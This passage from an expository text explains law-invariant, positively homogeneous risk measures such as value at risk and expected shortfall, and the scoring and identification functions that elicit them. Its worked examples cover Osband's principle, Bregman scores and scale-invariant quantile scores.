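# Law-invariant, positively homogeneous risk measures and the scoring functions that elicit them

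## Risk measures, scoring functions and identification functions

A risk measure assigns a single number to an uncertain financial loss. Banks and insurers hold capital against that number, and regulators often prescribe which measure to use. The two most common are value at risk, the smallest number that the loss will not exceed with a stated probability, such as 99 per cent, and expected shortfall, the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1 per cent. A scoring function assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. Statisticians and meteorologists developed scoring functions for many kinds of forecast, and these functions matter for risk measures because a bank's risk number is itself a forecast.

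A bank reports a number for the risk of tomorrow's loss. The next day, it observes one loss but not the probability distribution from which that loss came, so nobody can check the number against the true value of the risk measure. A supervisor who wants to judge the bank, or to choose between two of its models, has only the reported numbers and the losses that followed. Whether these are enough depends on the risk measure, because only some measures have a penalty under which the true value does best on average.

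X denotes the uncertain loss, x the loss that occurs and r the forecast. Losses are positive here, but much of the finance literature counts profits as positive, which flips the signs in its formulas. A simple example for hand calculations is a loss of 1 or 4 with probability one half each, which has mean 2.5.

### Properties of a risk measure

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, interpret a risk measure ρ as a capital requirement, where ρ(X) is the smallest amount of money that makes the position X acceptable to a supervisor. Four properties seem natural under this interpretation.

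| Property | Condition | Meaning for a portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | If X ≥ Y in every scenario, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) | A portfolio that always loses at least as much needs at least as much capital |
| Cash-additive | ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for every constant m | A certain extra loss of m raises the requirement by m, and spare cash of m lowers it by m |
| Positively homogeneous | ρ(cX) = cρ(X) for every c > 0 | Twice the position needs twice the capital |
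| Subadditive | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Merging two portfolios never creates a need for more capital |

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) called a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four desirable properties, here taken in their now standard form. The mean is coherent but hardly prudent, since it gives a capital requirement of 2.5 for a loss that may be 4. Value at risk is not coherent, because it can penalise diversification. Suppose two loans each cost the lender 1 with probability 4 per cent and never default together. At the 95 per cent level, each loan alone has a value at risk of 0. Together they produce a loss with probability 8 per cent, which exceeds the 5 per cent threshold, so their combined value at risk is 1.

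A standard objection to positive homogeneity is that a bank holding ten times as many shares may run more than ten times the risk, because selling that many shares pushes the price down. Föllmer and Weber note that under a coherent measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable however much it is scaled up, which they call questionable from a financial point of view. They prefer the wider family of convex risk measures, which still favour diversification but need not be positively homogeneous.

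One argument for positive homogeneity is that a bank that moves its accounts from dollars to cents multiplies every loss by 100 and would expect its risk number to grow by the same factor. A risk measure that doesn't scale this way must contain some constant in dollars, such as the size at which a position becomes hard to sell, and somebody has to choose it. Value at risk and expected shortfall contain no such constant.

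A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends on the loss only through the loss's probability distribution. If a fair coin is tossed, it then assigns the same risk to losing 4 on heads and 1 on tails as to losing 1 on heads and 4 on tails, because the two losses have the same distribution. Someone who thinks that a loss in a general crash is worse than an equal loss in a good year will want a measure that is not law-invariant. Measures of that kind are unusual in practice, and Ziegel (2013) notes in *Coherence and elicitability* that all the common coherent measures are law-invariant.

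Law invariance always holds relative to some reference probability. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the two bets above no longer have the same distribution, and a measure that treats them alike under one person's probabilities may look arbitrary under another's. *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals* (Liebrich and Wang, 2026) shows how an outsider who can observe the values of a bank's risk measure, but not the probability model behind them, can recover the model.

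Expected shortfall shows how the reference probability can be recovered from a risk measure. If it averages over the worst 10 per cent of cases, a loss of 1 that occurs only on an event of probability 2 per cent has an expected shortfall of 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. An outsider who knows the 10 per cent level can therefore work out the event's probability. If an event's probability exceeds 10 per cent, the outsider can split it into smaller events and add their probabilities. The general theorem applies even when the level is unknown. It uses the collection of all signed measures under which the integral of a loss never exceeds its risk. If this collection has a least upper bound, that bound is a multiple of the reference probability, provided that the reference probability has no atoms (every event of positive probability can be split into events of smaller positive probability). For value at risk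 the bound exists but is trivial, so Liebrich and Wang constructed a modified procedure. Their result is theoretical and comes with no algorithm. They call recovering the reference probability "elicitation", an older use of the word unrelated to the elicitability defined below.

### Grading a forecast against the loss that follows

A scoring function S(r, x) gives the penalty for the forecast r when the loss x occurs. A forecaster's result over n days is the average of S(r₁, x₁), …, S(rₙ, xₙ), and the forecaster with the lowest average ranks first. Any function of two numbers can rank forecasters this way, and it is easy to choose one that ranks them badly.

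Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, demonstrated this with a simulated, highly volatile asset value and three forecasters. A statistician knows the process and forecasts the true conditional mean every day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the average squared error was 5.07 for the statistician, 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But under absolute error, the pessimist beat the statistician, with 0.96 against 0.97. Under relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the forecast, the optimist won with 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97. The statistician lost because these penalties do not match the mean, the quantity she was forecasting. Absolute error, for example, suits forecasts of the median, which in this skewed example is less than half of the mean.

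The remedy is to fix the quantity first and then demand a penalty that suits it. Let T be a functional, that is, a rule that assigns a number T(F) to each distribution F in some class. A scoring function is consistent for T on that class if

E_F[S(T(F), X)] ≤ E_F[S(r, X)]

for every F in the class and every forecast r, where E_F is the expected value when X has distribution F. It is strictly consistent if equality holds only at r = T(F). The functional is elicitable on the class if it has a strictly consistent scoring function there.

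Squared error, S(r, x) = (r − x)², does this for the mean. With the loss of 1 or 4 the expected score is

½(r − 1)² + ½(r − 4)² = (r − 2.5)² + 2.25,

which is smallest at 2.5 and nowhere else. The same algebra works for any loss with a finite variance: the expected score is the squared distance from r to the mean, plus the variance.

This holds on average, but not necessarily on a single day. A forecaster who reports 2.5 receives a penalty of 2.25 every day. A rival who reports 4 receives a penalty of 0 on half the days and 9 on the others, so the rival can look better after one day. The rival's long-run average penalty is 4.5, twice as high.

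Strict consistency guarantees only that the true value has a better expected score than any other forecast. When two forecasts are both wrong, one would also like the closer one to score better. Fissler and Ziegel (2017), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, call a scoring function order-sensitive if a forecast that lies between the truth and a second forecast never has the worse expected score. For real-valued functionals, strict consistency implies order-sensitivity under weak conditions. If one forecast is too high and the other too low, order-sensitivity does not determine which scores better, and two strictly consistent scoring functions can rank them differently.

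An identification function serves to check one forecaster without a rival. It is a function V(r, x) such that, for every F in the class,

E_F[V(r, X)] = 0 exactly when r = T(F),

and a functional that has one is identifiable on that class. For the mean, V(r, x) = r − x works. On the loss of 1 or 4 its expected value is r − 2.5, which is zero only at the true mean and positive when the forecast is too high. An average of V far above zero, over many days, is therefore evidence that the forecasts ran high. An average near zero proves less, since a forecaster who is too high by 1 on odd days and too low by 1 on even days achieves it as well. Squared error does penalise that forecaster. The two functions are close relatives all the same: the derivative of (r − x)² with respect to r is 2(r − x), twice the identification function.

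Whether a scoring function is strictly consistent depends on the class of distributions considered. If a loss has a finite mean but infinite variance, its expected squared error is infinite for every forecast, so squared error is still consistent for the mean but no longer strictly consistent. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) gives a repair that, in its simplest case, subtracts x² from the squared error (r − x)², where r is the forecast and x is the outcome. This leaves r² − 2rx, whose expected value is finite whenever the mean is, and the mean is still the unique minimiser. The subtracted term depends only on the outcome, so it is the same for every forecaster. Scoring functions that differ only by a positive factor and a term of this kind are equivalent, meaning that they always rank forecasters in the same way.

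Every elicitable functional is law-invariant with respect to the probability used to compute the expected score. Suppose that a risk measure ρ assigns to each loss X the unique number r that minimises E[S(r, X)]. If X and Y have the same distribution, then E[S(r, X)] = E[S(r, Y)] for every r, so the two expected scores have the same minimiser and ρ(X) = ρ(Y). The score S(r, x) depends on the outcome only through the size of the loss, so no choice of S can make a loss in a crash count for more than an equal loss in a good year.

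### Convex level sets

The vocabulary is fairly recent. Murphy and Daan introduced the term "consistent" in 1985 for scoring rules that match the instruction a forecaster has received. In the same year, Kent Osband developed the general notion of elicitability in an unpublished doctoral thesis. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in *Eliciting properties of probability distributions* (2008). Gneiting (2011) combined these ideas for point forecasts and showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable. Ziegel then asked which coherent risk measures are elicitable.

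Osband also found the most useful test for elicitability, which is that an elicitable functional must have convex level sets. If two distributions have the same value t, then every mixture of them in the class also has the value t. A loss drawn from a mixture comes from one of the two distributions, chosen by a coin toss that may be biased. Mixing differs from diversification, which combines the losses themselves. Half of a certain loss of 1 plus half of a certain loss of 4 is a certain loss of 2.5, whereas a fair coin toss between them gives a loss of either 1 or 4.

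The proof takes three lines. Let S be strictly consistent for T, let T(F) = T(G) = t, and let H = (1 − p)F + pG with p between 0 and 1. Then for every r,

E_H[S(r, X)] = (1 − p)E_F[S(r, X)] + pE_G[S(r, X)] ≥ (1 − p)E_F[S(t, X)] + pE_G[S(t, X)] = E_H[S(t, X)].

So t minimises the expected score under H, and strict consistency leaves T(H) = t as the only possibility.

Identifiable functionals also satisfy this condition, because the expected value of V(t, X) under the mixture is a weighted average of two zeros. The condition has some appeal outside forecasting too. Föllmer and Weber describe it as a requirement on compound lotteries: if two lotteries require the same capital, a random choice between them should require that capital as well.

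The variance fails the test. A certain loss of 1 and a certain loss of 4 both have variance zero, but their equal mixture has variance 2.25, so no scoring function can elicit the variance on a class that contains these three distributions. Brehmer points out that the variance is elicitable on the class of distributions with mean zero and finite variance, because there it equals the mean of X², which is elicitable. Expected shortfall also fails the test on the classes of distributions that matter in practice.

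Passing the test does not always suffice. Consider the worst case, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. It is law-invariant and coherent, and it has convex level sets, since a mixture of two losses with the same worst case has that worst case again. Yet Ziegel proves that it is not elicitable. Suppose that S were strictly consistent for it, and let the loss be 4 with a small probability p and 1 otherwise. The worst case is 4, so the forecast 4 must have a lower expected score than the forecast 1:

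pS(4, 4) + (1 − p)S(4, 1) < pS(1, 4) + (1 − p)S(1, 1).

As p tends to zero, the inequality becomes S(4, 1) ≤ S(1, 1). But a loss that equals 1 with certainty has worst case 1, so strict consistency implies S(1, 1) < S(4, 1), a contradiction.

Eliciting the set of all numbers at or above the worst-case loss is a weaker requirement than eliciting the worst case itself. The penalty max(x − r, 0), where x is the realised loss and r is the reported number, meets this requirement because its expected value is zero exactly when r is in that set. It is of little use to a supervisor, because a bank that reports an absurdly large number also incurs no penalty.

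The worst case is not continuous, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing 4 moves it from 1 to 4. The theorems showing that convex level sets are sufficient as well as necessary assume continuity, among other conditions, so they do not apply to risk measures that jump like this.

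## The mean: how an identification function determines the scoring functions

Squared error is a strictly consistent scoring function for the mean, and r − x is an identification function for it. Other identification functions for the mean are trivial variations on r − x, but some other strictly consistent scoring functions rank forecasters quite differently from squared error. Both facts follow from a calculation with distributions on two outcomes, and the same calculation works for many other functionals.

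### What the mean determines about V

Let V be any identification function for the mean. Pick a forecast r, an outcome x below it and an outcome y above it. Only one distribution on these two outcomes has mean r. It gives x the probability p = (y − r)/(y − x) and y the probability 1 − p = (r − x)/(y − x). Since r is the true mean of this distribution, the expected value of V is zero:

pV(r, x) + (1 − p)V(r, y) = 0.

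The probabilities therefore determine the ratio of the two values:

V(r, x)/V(r, y) = −(1 − p)/p = (r − x)/(r − y).

A loss that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3 has mean 2, so V(2, 4) must be −2 times V(2, 1). This matches the distances from the forecast r = 2, since 4 is twice as far away as 1 and on the other side.

The equation for the ratio also says that V(r, x)/(r − x) = V(r, y)/(r − y). The left side does not contain y and the right side does not contain x, so both equal some number h(r) that depends on the forecast alone. Hence

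V(r, x) = h(r)(r − x)

for every outcome x. (At x = r both sides are zero, because a certain loss of r has mean r.) The factor h(r) cannot be zero, since r would then pass as the mean of every distribution. Any other factor is allowed, because multiplying an expected value by a non-zero number doesn't change whether it is zero.

Two-point distributions are convenient, but a realistic class of loss distributions may contain none. Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022), in *Osband's Principle for Identification Functions*, prove that the result holds without them and for functionals other than the mean. In one dimension the argument is the one above with whole distributions in place of outcomes. Let V and V′ be identification functions for the same functional. Fix r and take a distribution F under which V(r, X) has expected value a > 0, and a distribution G under which it has expected value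 −b < 0. Draw from F with probability b/(a + b) and from G otherwise. Under this mixture the expected value of V(r, X) is zero, so r is the true value, so the expected value of V′(r, X) is zero too. That gives

E_F[V′(r, X)]/E_F[V(r, X)] = E_G[V′(r, X)]/E_G[V(r, X)],

and the common ratio is again a factor h(r) that doesn't depend on the distribution.

The argument requires the class of distributions to be convex, meaning that it contains the mixtures of its members. For each r, the class must also contain some distributions that give V(r, X) a positive expected value and some that give it a negative one. Dimitriadis and colleagues add regularity conditions to extend the result from expected values to the functions themselves. The main one is that the class contains distributions concentrated as tightly as one likes around any single outcome.

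The uniqueness result relies on the class of distributions being convex. On the class of symmetric distributions with strictly increasing distribution functions, the mean equals the median, so r − x and the function that is ½ for x ≤ r and −½ for x > r are both identification functions, although neither is a multiple of the other. The result does not apply here because a mixture of two symmetric distributions with different centres is usually asymmetric, so the class is not convex.

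The sign of V is a convention. From here on, the expected value of V is positive exactly when the forecast is too high, as it is for V = r − x.

### From V to a scoring function

Suppose that S is strictly consistent and smooth in the forecast. Its expected value has a minimum at the true value, so the derivative of the expected score is zero there. This is the property that an identification function has, and the uniqueness argument applies to the derivative of S as well. Gneiting carries it out with a two-point distribution whose true value is r. Both V(r, ·) and the derivative of S at r average to zero under the same two probabilities, so their ratio is the same at both outcomes. The result is Osband's principle:

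∂S(r, x)/∂r = h(r)V(r, x).

The function h must not be negative. The slope of the expected score at r is h(r)E[V(r, X)]. With a positive h, this slope is negative below the true value and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest at the true value. If the true value lay inside an interval where h was negative, a forecaster could lower the expected score by moving the forecast away from the true value.

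Conversely, any positive h yields a strictly consistent scoring function, as long as the expected values exist. The function h can also be zero in places, provided it is never negative and has a positive integral over every interval of forecasts. *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues, 2014) gives an extreme example. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 are numbered, and h is 1 on an interval of radius 5⁻ⁿ around the n-th, for every n, and 0 elsewhere. These intervals have a total length of at most ½, so h is zero on at least half of the range between 0 and 1. But every interval of forecasts in that range contains a rational number, so h is 1 on part of it and the integral is positive.

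Osband's proof assumed that the class contains every distribution with finitely many outcomes. He conjectured that the principle also holds for distributions with densities. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved a version that covers these distributions in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*. They showed that the derivative of the expected score equals h(r)E_F[V(r, X)] for every F in the class, where h is a matrix if the functional has several components. Because the theorem uses the derivative of the expected score rather than of the score itself, it can cover scoring functions with kinks. For example, absolute error, |r − x|, has no derivative at r = x, but its expected value has one if X has a continuous density.

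### Bregman scores

For the mean, Osband's principle reads ∂S(r, x)/∂r = h(r)(r − x), and one can integrate it by hand. Let φ be a function whose second derivative is h. Start the integral at the outcome x, so that a perfect forecast has penalty zero, and integrate by parts:

S(r, x) = ∫ₓʳ h(t)(t − x) dt = φ′(r)(r − x) − ∫ₓʳ φ′(t) dt = φ(x) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(x − r).

Statisticians call this a Bregman score. The penalty is the vertical gap at x between the graph of φ and its tangent at r. Since h is not negative, φ is convex, so its graph lies on or above every tangent and the penalty is never negative.

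One can check strict consistency directly. Let m be the true mean. Brehmer works out the difference in expected scores between the forecasts r and m, in which the terms that depend on the outcome alone cancel:

E[S(r, X)] − E[S(m, X)] = φ(m) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(m − r) = S(r, m).

Forecasting r instead of m therefore raises the expected penalty by the penalty r would receive if the outcome were exactly m. If φ is strictly convex, this increase is positive for every r other than m.

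The choice φ(x) = x² gives squared error, with h equal to 2 everywhere. For positive losses another choice is φ(x) = −log x, with h(r) = 1/r², which gives

S(r, x) = x/r − log(x/r) − 1.

Econometricians call this score QLIKE and use it for volatility forecasts. For the loss that is 1 or 4 with equal probability, its expected value is 2.5/r + log r − log 2 − 1. The derivative is (r − 2.5)/r², which is zero only at the mean, r = 2.5.

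| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected QLIKE score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.379 |
| 2.5 (the mean) | 2.25 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 0.318 |

Both scores rank the true mean first, as they must, but squared error ranks 1.5 ahead of 4, while QLIKE reverses that order. The difference comes from the weights h. A wrong forecast r raises the expected score above its minimum by the integral of h(t)(t − m) from m to r, so h determines how much an error counts at each point of the scale. Squared error gives all points the same weight. QLIKE's weight, 1/r², is about 0.44 at 1.5 and about 0.06 at 4, so it penalizes forecasts that are too low far more heavily than those that are too high.

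For losses with infinite variance, one can choose a suitable φ instead of subtracting x² from the squared error. Fissler and Ziegel use φ(x) = x²/(1 + |x|), which is strictly convex but grows only in proportion to |x|. Its Bregman score has a finite expected value and is strictly consistent for all distributions with a finite mean. Its weight is h(r) = 2/(1 + |r|)³, which decreases quickly as |r| grows.

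Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild conditions, every consistent scoring function for the mean is a Bregman score for some convex φ. Gneiting spells out the conditions: the score is never negative and is zero for a perfect forecast, it is continuous in the forecast, and it has a continuous derivative in the forecast except where forecast and outcome coincide.

### When convex level sets are enough

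So far the existence of V has been an assumption. Steinwart and colleagues show when convex level sets guarantee it. They consider the class of all distributions with a bounded density relative to some fixed finite measure, for instance all bounded densities on the losses between 0 and 10. The functional T must satisfy two conditions on this class:

- It is continuous. If two distributions assign nearly the same probability to every event, their values of T are close.
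- It is nowhere locally constant. Arbitrarily close to any distribution with value t there are distributions with a smaller value and others with a larger one, unless t is an endpoint of the range of T.

Under these conditions T has convex level sets if and only if it is identifiable, and if and only if it is elicitable. Moreover, every scoring function that is strictly order-sensitive (on either side of the truth, a forecast further away always has a higher expected score) and does not change too abruptly with the forecast has the form

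S(r, x) = ∫ h(t)V*(t, x) dt + κ(x), with t running from r₀ to r.

Here r₀ is an arbitrary starting point, κ depends on the outcome alone, and h is a weight of the kind described above. V* is the identification function V scaled so that its largest absolute value over all outcomes is 1. For the mean of a loss between 0 and 10, V*(r, x) is r − x divided by the larger of r and 10 − r. The scaling removes the free factor in V, leaving only h and κ to choose.

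Osband showed that elicitability implies convex level sets. For the converse, let t be a fixed value. If the level sets are convex and T is continuous, the distributions with T below t form a convex set, and so do those with T above t. The Hahn–Banach theorem then gives a hyperplane that separates the two sets. This hyperplane consists of the distributions under which some function of the outcome has expected value zero, and that function serves as V(t, ·). Integrating V over t gives the scoring function.

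The last step needs more justification. The separation argument treats each t separately and doesn't control how V varies with t, so it isn't clear that V can be integrated over t. An earlier proof by Lambert fails at this step when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Steinwart and colleagues found no simple repair and used a different argument. Their proof shows that V exists but does not construct it, so one still has to derive V for each particular functional.

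The mean violates the continuity condition when losses have no upper limit. Consider a loss of 1/ε with probability ε and of zero otherwise. As ε shrinks, its distribution approaches that of a loss that is always zero, but its mean remains 1. The theorem therefore covers the mean only on a bounded range of losses, though Savage's theorem covers the unbounded case. The median can also be discontinuous. If the loss is 4 with a probability just below one half and 1 otherwise, the median is 1, and it jumps to 4 once the probability passes one half. For quantiles, Steinwart and colleagues therefore work with densities that stay above some positive number, which prevents such jumps.

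The mode, the point at which a density peaks, is law-invariant and positively homogeneous. It also has convex level sets, since a mixture of two single-peaked densities with the same peak has that peak again. But these properties do not make the mode elicitable, because it is not continuous. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) prove in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that it is neither elicitable nor identifiable, even among distributions with continuous, single-peaked densities.

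Their proof that the mode is not identifiable is by contradiction. Suppose that V is an identification function for the mode, and take the uniform distribution on an interval from a to b that contains r. Densities with a single peak at r can come arbitrarily close to this uniform distribution. The expected value of V(r, X) is zero under each of them, so it is also zero under the uniform distribution. Now let the interval start at r and vary b. The integral of V(r, x) from r to b is zero for every b, so V(r, x) must be zero for almost every x above r. The same holds below r. V(r, X) therefore has expected value zero under every density, including those that peak elsewhere, which contradicts the assumption that V identifies the mode.

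By contrast, the mode is elicitable on discrete distributions with a single most probable outcome. The penalty that is 0 if the forecast r equals the outcome X and 1 otherwise has expected value 1 − P(X = r), which is smallest when r is the most probable outcome. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler report that this penalty is essentially the only strictly consistent scoring function for the mode on the class of all discrete distributions.

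The worst-case loss has convex level sets but no scoring function. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) studies a larger family that includes it, the functionals whose value at any mixture is the larger of the values at its two components. Tail heaviness is another example, because the heavier tail dominates however small its weight in the mixture. All such functionals have convex level sets, but none is elicitable unless it is constant. As with the worst-case loss, the obstacle is that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make the value jump.

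### The freedom of h

A functional determines its identification function V only up to a factor that depends on the forecast r. For a single forecast this factor doesn't matter, because it multiplies V(r, x) by the same number for every outcome x. For the mean, every version of V changes sign at x = r. The factor does matter for the scoring function S, because S integrates over forecasts and the factor changes how much each one contributes. Brehmer notes that h is unique once S and V are given. Two Bregman scores are therefore equivalent only if their weights h are proportional, so weights that are not proportional give essentially different scoring functions for the mean.

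The choice of h can change which of the forecasts 1.5 and 4 scores better. For any Bregman score, the difference between their two penalties is a linear function of the outcome, so the comparison over many days depends only on the average loss. The forecast 4 has the lower average penalty if the average loss exceeds a threshold equal to the average of all numbers between 1.5 and 4, weighted by h. This threshold is 2.75 for squared error and about 2.35 for QLIKE. The true mean of 2.5 lies between these thresholds, so squared error favours 1.5 and QLIKE favours 4. A suitable h can put the threshold anywhere strictly between 1.5 and 4. The same holds for any two forecasts, so whenever the true mean lies strictly between them, some strictly consistent scoring function favours the lower one and another favours the higher one.

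An observer cannot infer h from truthful forecasts and realized losses, however many there are. A forecaster who believes that the loss is 1 or 4 with equal probability reports 2.5 under squared error, QLIKE and every other strictly consistent scoring function for the mean. The observer could learn about h only by seeing the forecaster choose between values that both differ from her expected loss. For example, if she may report only 1.5 or 4, she picks 1.5 under squared error and 4 under QLIKE.

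The choice of h must therefore rest on something other than the functional and the truthful reports. In their work on order-sensitivity, Fissler and Ziegel advise a decision-maker who knows the cost of acting on a wrong forecast to use that cost as the score. When that cost is unknown, they consider the best choice an open problem, but they insist that the evaluator announce the scoring function before looking at the data, so that she can't pick the one that produces the ranking she wants. They also cite Patton's result that in finite samples the choice can affect any ranking, not only comparisons between wrong forecasts.

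Requiring more of S than consistency also narrows the choice. If the penalty may depend only on the error r − x, then h(r)(r − x) must also depend only on r − x, so h is constant and squared error is the only Bregman score left, up to a constant factor. If instead a change of currency must not change the rankings of forecasts of positive losses, h must be a power of r, as it is for both squared error and QLIKE.

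## Value at risk: what positive homogeneity implies for a scoring function

Value at risk at level α is the α-quantile of the loss, the smallest number r for which P(X ≤ r) is at least α. It is positively homogeneous because, for any c > 0, cX ≤ cr holds exactly when X ≤ r. Like the mean, it has many strictly consistent scoring functions. Only some of them rank forecasts the same way after a change of currency, so a risk measure's homogeneity does not guarantee that its scoring functions are homogeneous.

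### The scoring functions for a quantile

The usual identification function for value at risk is

V(r, x) = 1{x ≤ r} − α,

where 1{x ≤ r} is 1 if x ≤ r and 0 otherwise. At the 95 per cent level, V equals 0.05 on a day when the loss stays within the forecast and −0.95 on a day when it does not. These values average to zero if the loss exceeds the forecast on 5 per cent of days. The size of the excess is irrelevant: against a forecast of 4, a loss of 4.01 counts the same as a loss of 400.

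The expected value of V is F(r) − α, where F(r) = P(X ≤ r), and it can skip zero where F jumps. For example, a loss of 1 or 4 with equal probability has a 95 per cent value at risk of 4. The expected value of V is −0.45 for forecasts from 1 up to just below 4, and 0.05 from 4 onwards, so it is never zero. No other V works either, by an argument that Fissler and Ziegel give for any level. A certain loss of 1 has value at risk 1, so V(1, 1) must be zero. A loss of 1 with probability 96 per cent and 4 otherwise also has value at risk 1, so V(1, 4) must be zero as well. But then the expected value of V at the forecast 1 would also be zero for a certain loss of 4, whose value at risk is 4. Identification therefore requires that F equal α at the quantile, as it does for continuous distributions.

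Scoring functions can cope with such jumps. Osband's principle suggests integrating V with a weight h. If G is a function with derivative h, the result is

S(r, x) = (1{x ≤ r} − α)(G(r) − G(x)), with G increasing.

In *Elicitability and backtesting*, Nolde and Ziegel (2017) credit this family to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), and note that under mild conditions it contains every consistent score for value at risk, up to equivalence. The standard choice, G(r) = r, gives the score that statisticians call the pinball loss. At the 95 per cent level, this score adds 0.95 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. At the 50 per cent level, it is half the absolute error.

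Strict consistency follows from one formula. If q is the true quantile, then

E[S(r, X)] − E[S(q, X)] = ∫ (F(t) − α) dG(t), with t running from q to r.

If the quantile is unique, F(t) is below α to the left of q and above α to the right, so the integral is positive for every r other than q. This holds even if F never equals α. For the loss of 1 or 4, the expected pinball loss at the 95 per cent level falls by 0.45 per unit between 1 and 4 and rises by 0.05 per unit beyond 4, so its only minimum is at 4. At the 50 per cent level, every number from 1 to 4 is a median and all have the same expected score, so no score can distinguish between them.

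Nolde and Ziegel also require G(X) to have a finite expected value. This is a mild restriction, since G can be bounded. With G(r) = arctan r, the score is strictly consistent even for losses whose mean is infinite, provided the quantile is unique.

For the mean, squared error always gives a forecast closer to the truth a lower expected score, whichever side of the truth it is on. Fissler and Ziegel prove that no sufficiently smooth score for a quantile has this property if the class of distributions is convex and contains all shifts of some distribution.

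The argument is easiest to see at the 99 per cent level. The slope of the expected score is h(r)(F(r) − 0.99), and its size is about 0.01h(r) far above the true value and about 0.99h(r) far below it. Forecasts at equal distances on either side can therefore have equal expected scores only if h is about 99 times as large at the upper forecast as at the lower one. Let d be very large. If the true value is d, comparing the forecasts 0 and 2d shows that h(2d) is about 99 times h(0). If the true value is −d, h(0) is likewise about 99 times h(−2d), so h(2d) is about 9,801 times h(−2d). But if the true value is 0, comparing −2d and 2d gives a factor of about 99, which is a contradiction. For the median the factor is 1 and the contradiction disappears. The symmetry condition then holds only if every distribution in the class is symmetric, which fails because a convex class that contains shifts also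 contains asymmetric mixtures.

### Rescaling a scoring function

A change of unit multiplies all forecasts and outcomes by the same positive number c. Suppose that S is strictly consistent for a positively homogeneous functional T, on a class that contains cX whenever it contains X. Define a new score by

S_c(r, x) = S(cr, cx).

The expected value of S_c(r, X) is E[S(cr, cX)]. Because S is strictly consistent for T, this is smallest only when cr equals T(cX), which is cT(X) by homogeneity. So r = T(X) is the only minimiser, and S_c is also strictly consistent for T.

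If S elicits value at risk, positive homogeneity implies that the rescaled score S_c(r, y) = S(cr, cy) also elicits it for every c > 0. But S_c may rank forecasters differently from S. In the quantile family, rescaling replaces G(r) by G(cr). If G(r) = r + r³, the new function is cr + c³r³, which is not a multiple of the old one unless c = 1.

An example with two days and two forecasters of the median shows the consequence. The outcomes are 1 and 10. Forecaster A says 1 and 12, so she is right on the first day and too high by 2 on the second. Forecaster B says 4 and 10, so he is too high by 3 on the first day and right on the second. At the 50 per cent level the penalty is half the distance between G(r) and G(x). With G(r) = r + r³, the total penalties are

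- for A, ½(G(12) − G(10)) = ½(1740 − 1010) = 365;
- for B, ½(G(4) − G(1)) = ½(68 − 2) = 33.

B wins easily. Reporting in hundreds of millions instead of millions divides all amounts by 100. A's penalty then becomes ½(0.121728 − 0.101) ≈ 0.0104 and B's becomes ½(0.040064 − 0.010001) ≈ 0.0150, so A wins, even though the forecasts and outcomes are the same sums of money as before.

For small numbers the term r dominates G and the score behaves like absolute error, so A's error of 2 scores better than B's error of 3. For large numbers r³ dominates, and an error near 10 is penalized far more than an error near 1. The formula r + r³ adds an amount of money to the cube of an amount of money, which makes sense only if it stands for r + r³/k², where the hidden constant k is one unit of the original currency. Value at risk contains no such constant, so anyone who uses this score introduces one, perhaps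 without noticing.

### Scores that respect a change of unit

A score has homogeneous score differences of degree b if

S(cr, cx) − S(cr′, cx) = cᵇ(S(r, x) − S(r′, x))

for all forecasts r and r′, all outcomes x and all c > 0. A change of unit then multiplies every difference in average penalty by the same positive number, so it cannot change a ranking. The condition concerns differences because a term that depends on the outcome alone affects no comparison.

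For quantiles, the condition is also necessary. Suppose A makes her error on m days and B makes his on n days. The ranking depends on whether m times one increment of G exceeds n times another. Since m and n are arbitrary, a change of unit preserves the rankings only if it preserves all ratios between increments of G. Rescaling by c must therefore multiply every increment by the same factor k(c). Rescaling by c and then by d multiplies increments by k(c)k(d), so k(cd) = k(c)k(d). Since G is increasing, k(c) must be a power of c.

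The admissible functions G follow by elementary algebra. Take positive forecasts r and r′ and an outcome below both. The score difference is (1 − α)(G(r) − G(r′)), so the condition becomes

G(cr) − G(cr′) = cᵇ(G(r) − G(r′)).

Set r′ = 1 and write g(r) = G(r) − G(1). Then g(cr) = g(c) + cᵇg(r). If b = 0, this is the equation g(cr) = g(c) + g(r), whose only increasing solutions are positive multiples of the logarithm. If b is not zero, swap c and r. The left side stays the same, so the two right sides are equal:

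g(c) + cᵇg(r) = g(r) + rᵇg(c), and hence g(r)/(rᵇ − 1) = g(c)/(cᵇ − 1).

The common ratio is a constant. On positive forecasts, the only possibilities are therefore

- G(r) = a + krᵇ, where k has the same sign as b;
- G(r) = a + k log r, where k is positive and b = 0.

The constant a cancels out of every score and k is a common factor, so for positive forecasts the degree b determines the score up to equivalence. Fissler and Ziegel observe that invariance often narrows the choice of score this way when forecasting a single number, but not necessarily when forecasting several together.

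If forecasts may also be negative, only positive degrees remain. An increasing G built from a negative power or a logarithm tends to minus infinity as r falls to zero, so it cannot be extended to negative r and remain increasing. For degree b > 0, Nolde and Ziegel find that G(r) is c₀rᵇ for r ≥ 0 and −c₀′|r|ᵇ for r < 0, with c₀ and c₀′ positive. The degree no longer determines the score, because the ratio of the constants is free. This ratio sets the weight of errors among negative forecasts, where a bank expects a profit even at the chosen quantile, relative to errors among positive ones.

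The logarithm needs some care if the outcome can be a profit, since log x does not exist for negative x. Nolde and Ziegel avoid the difficulty by writing the score as

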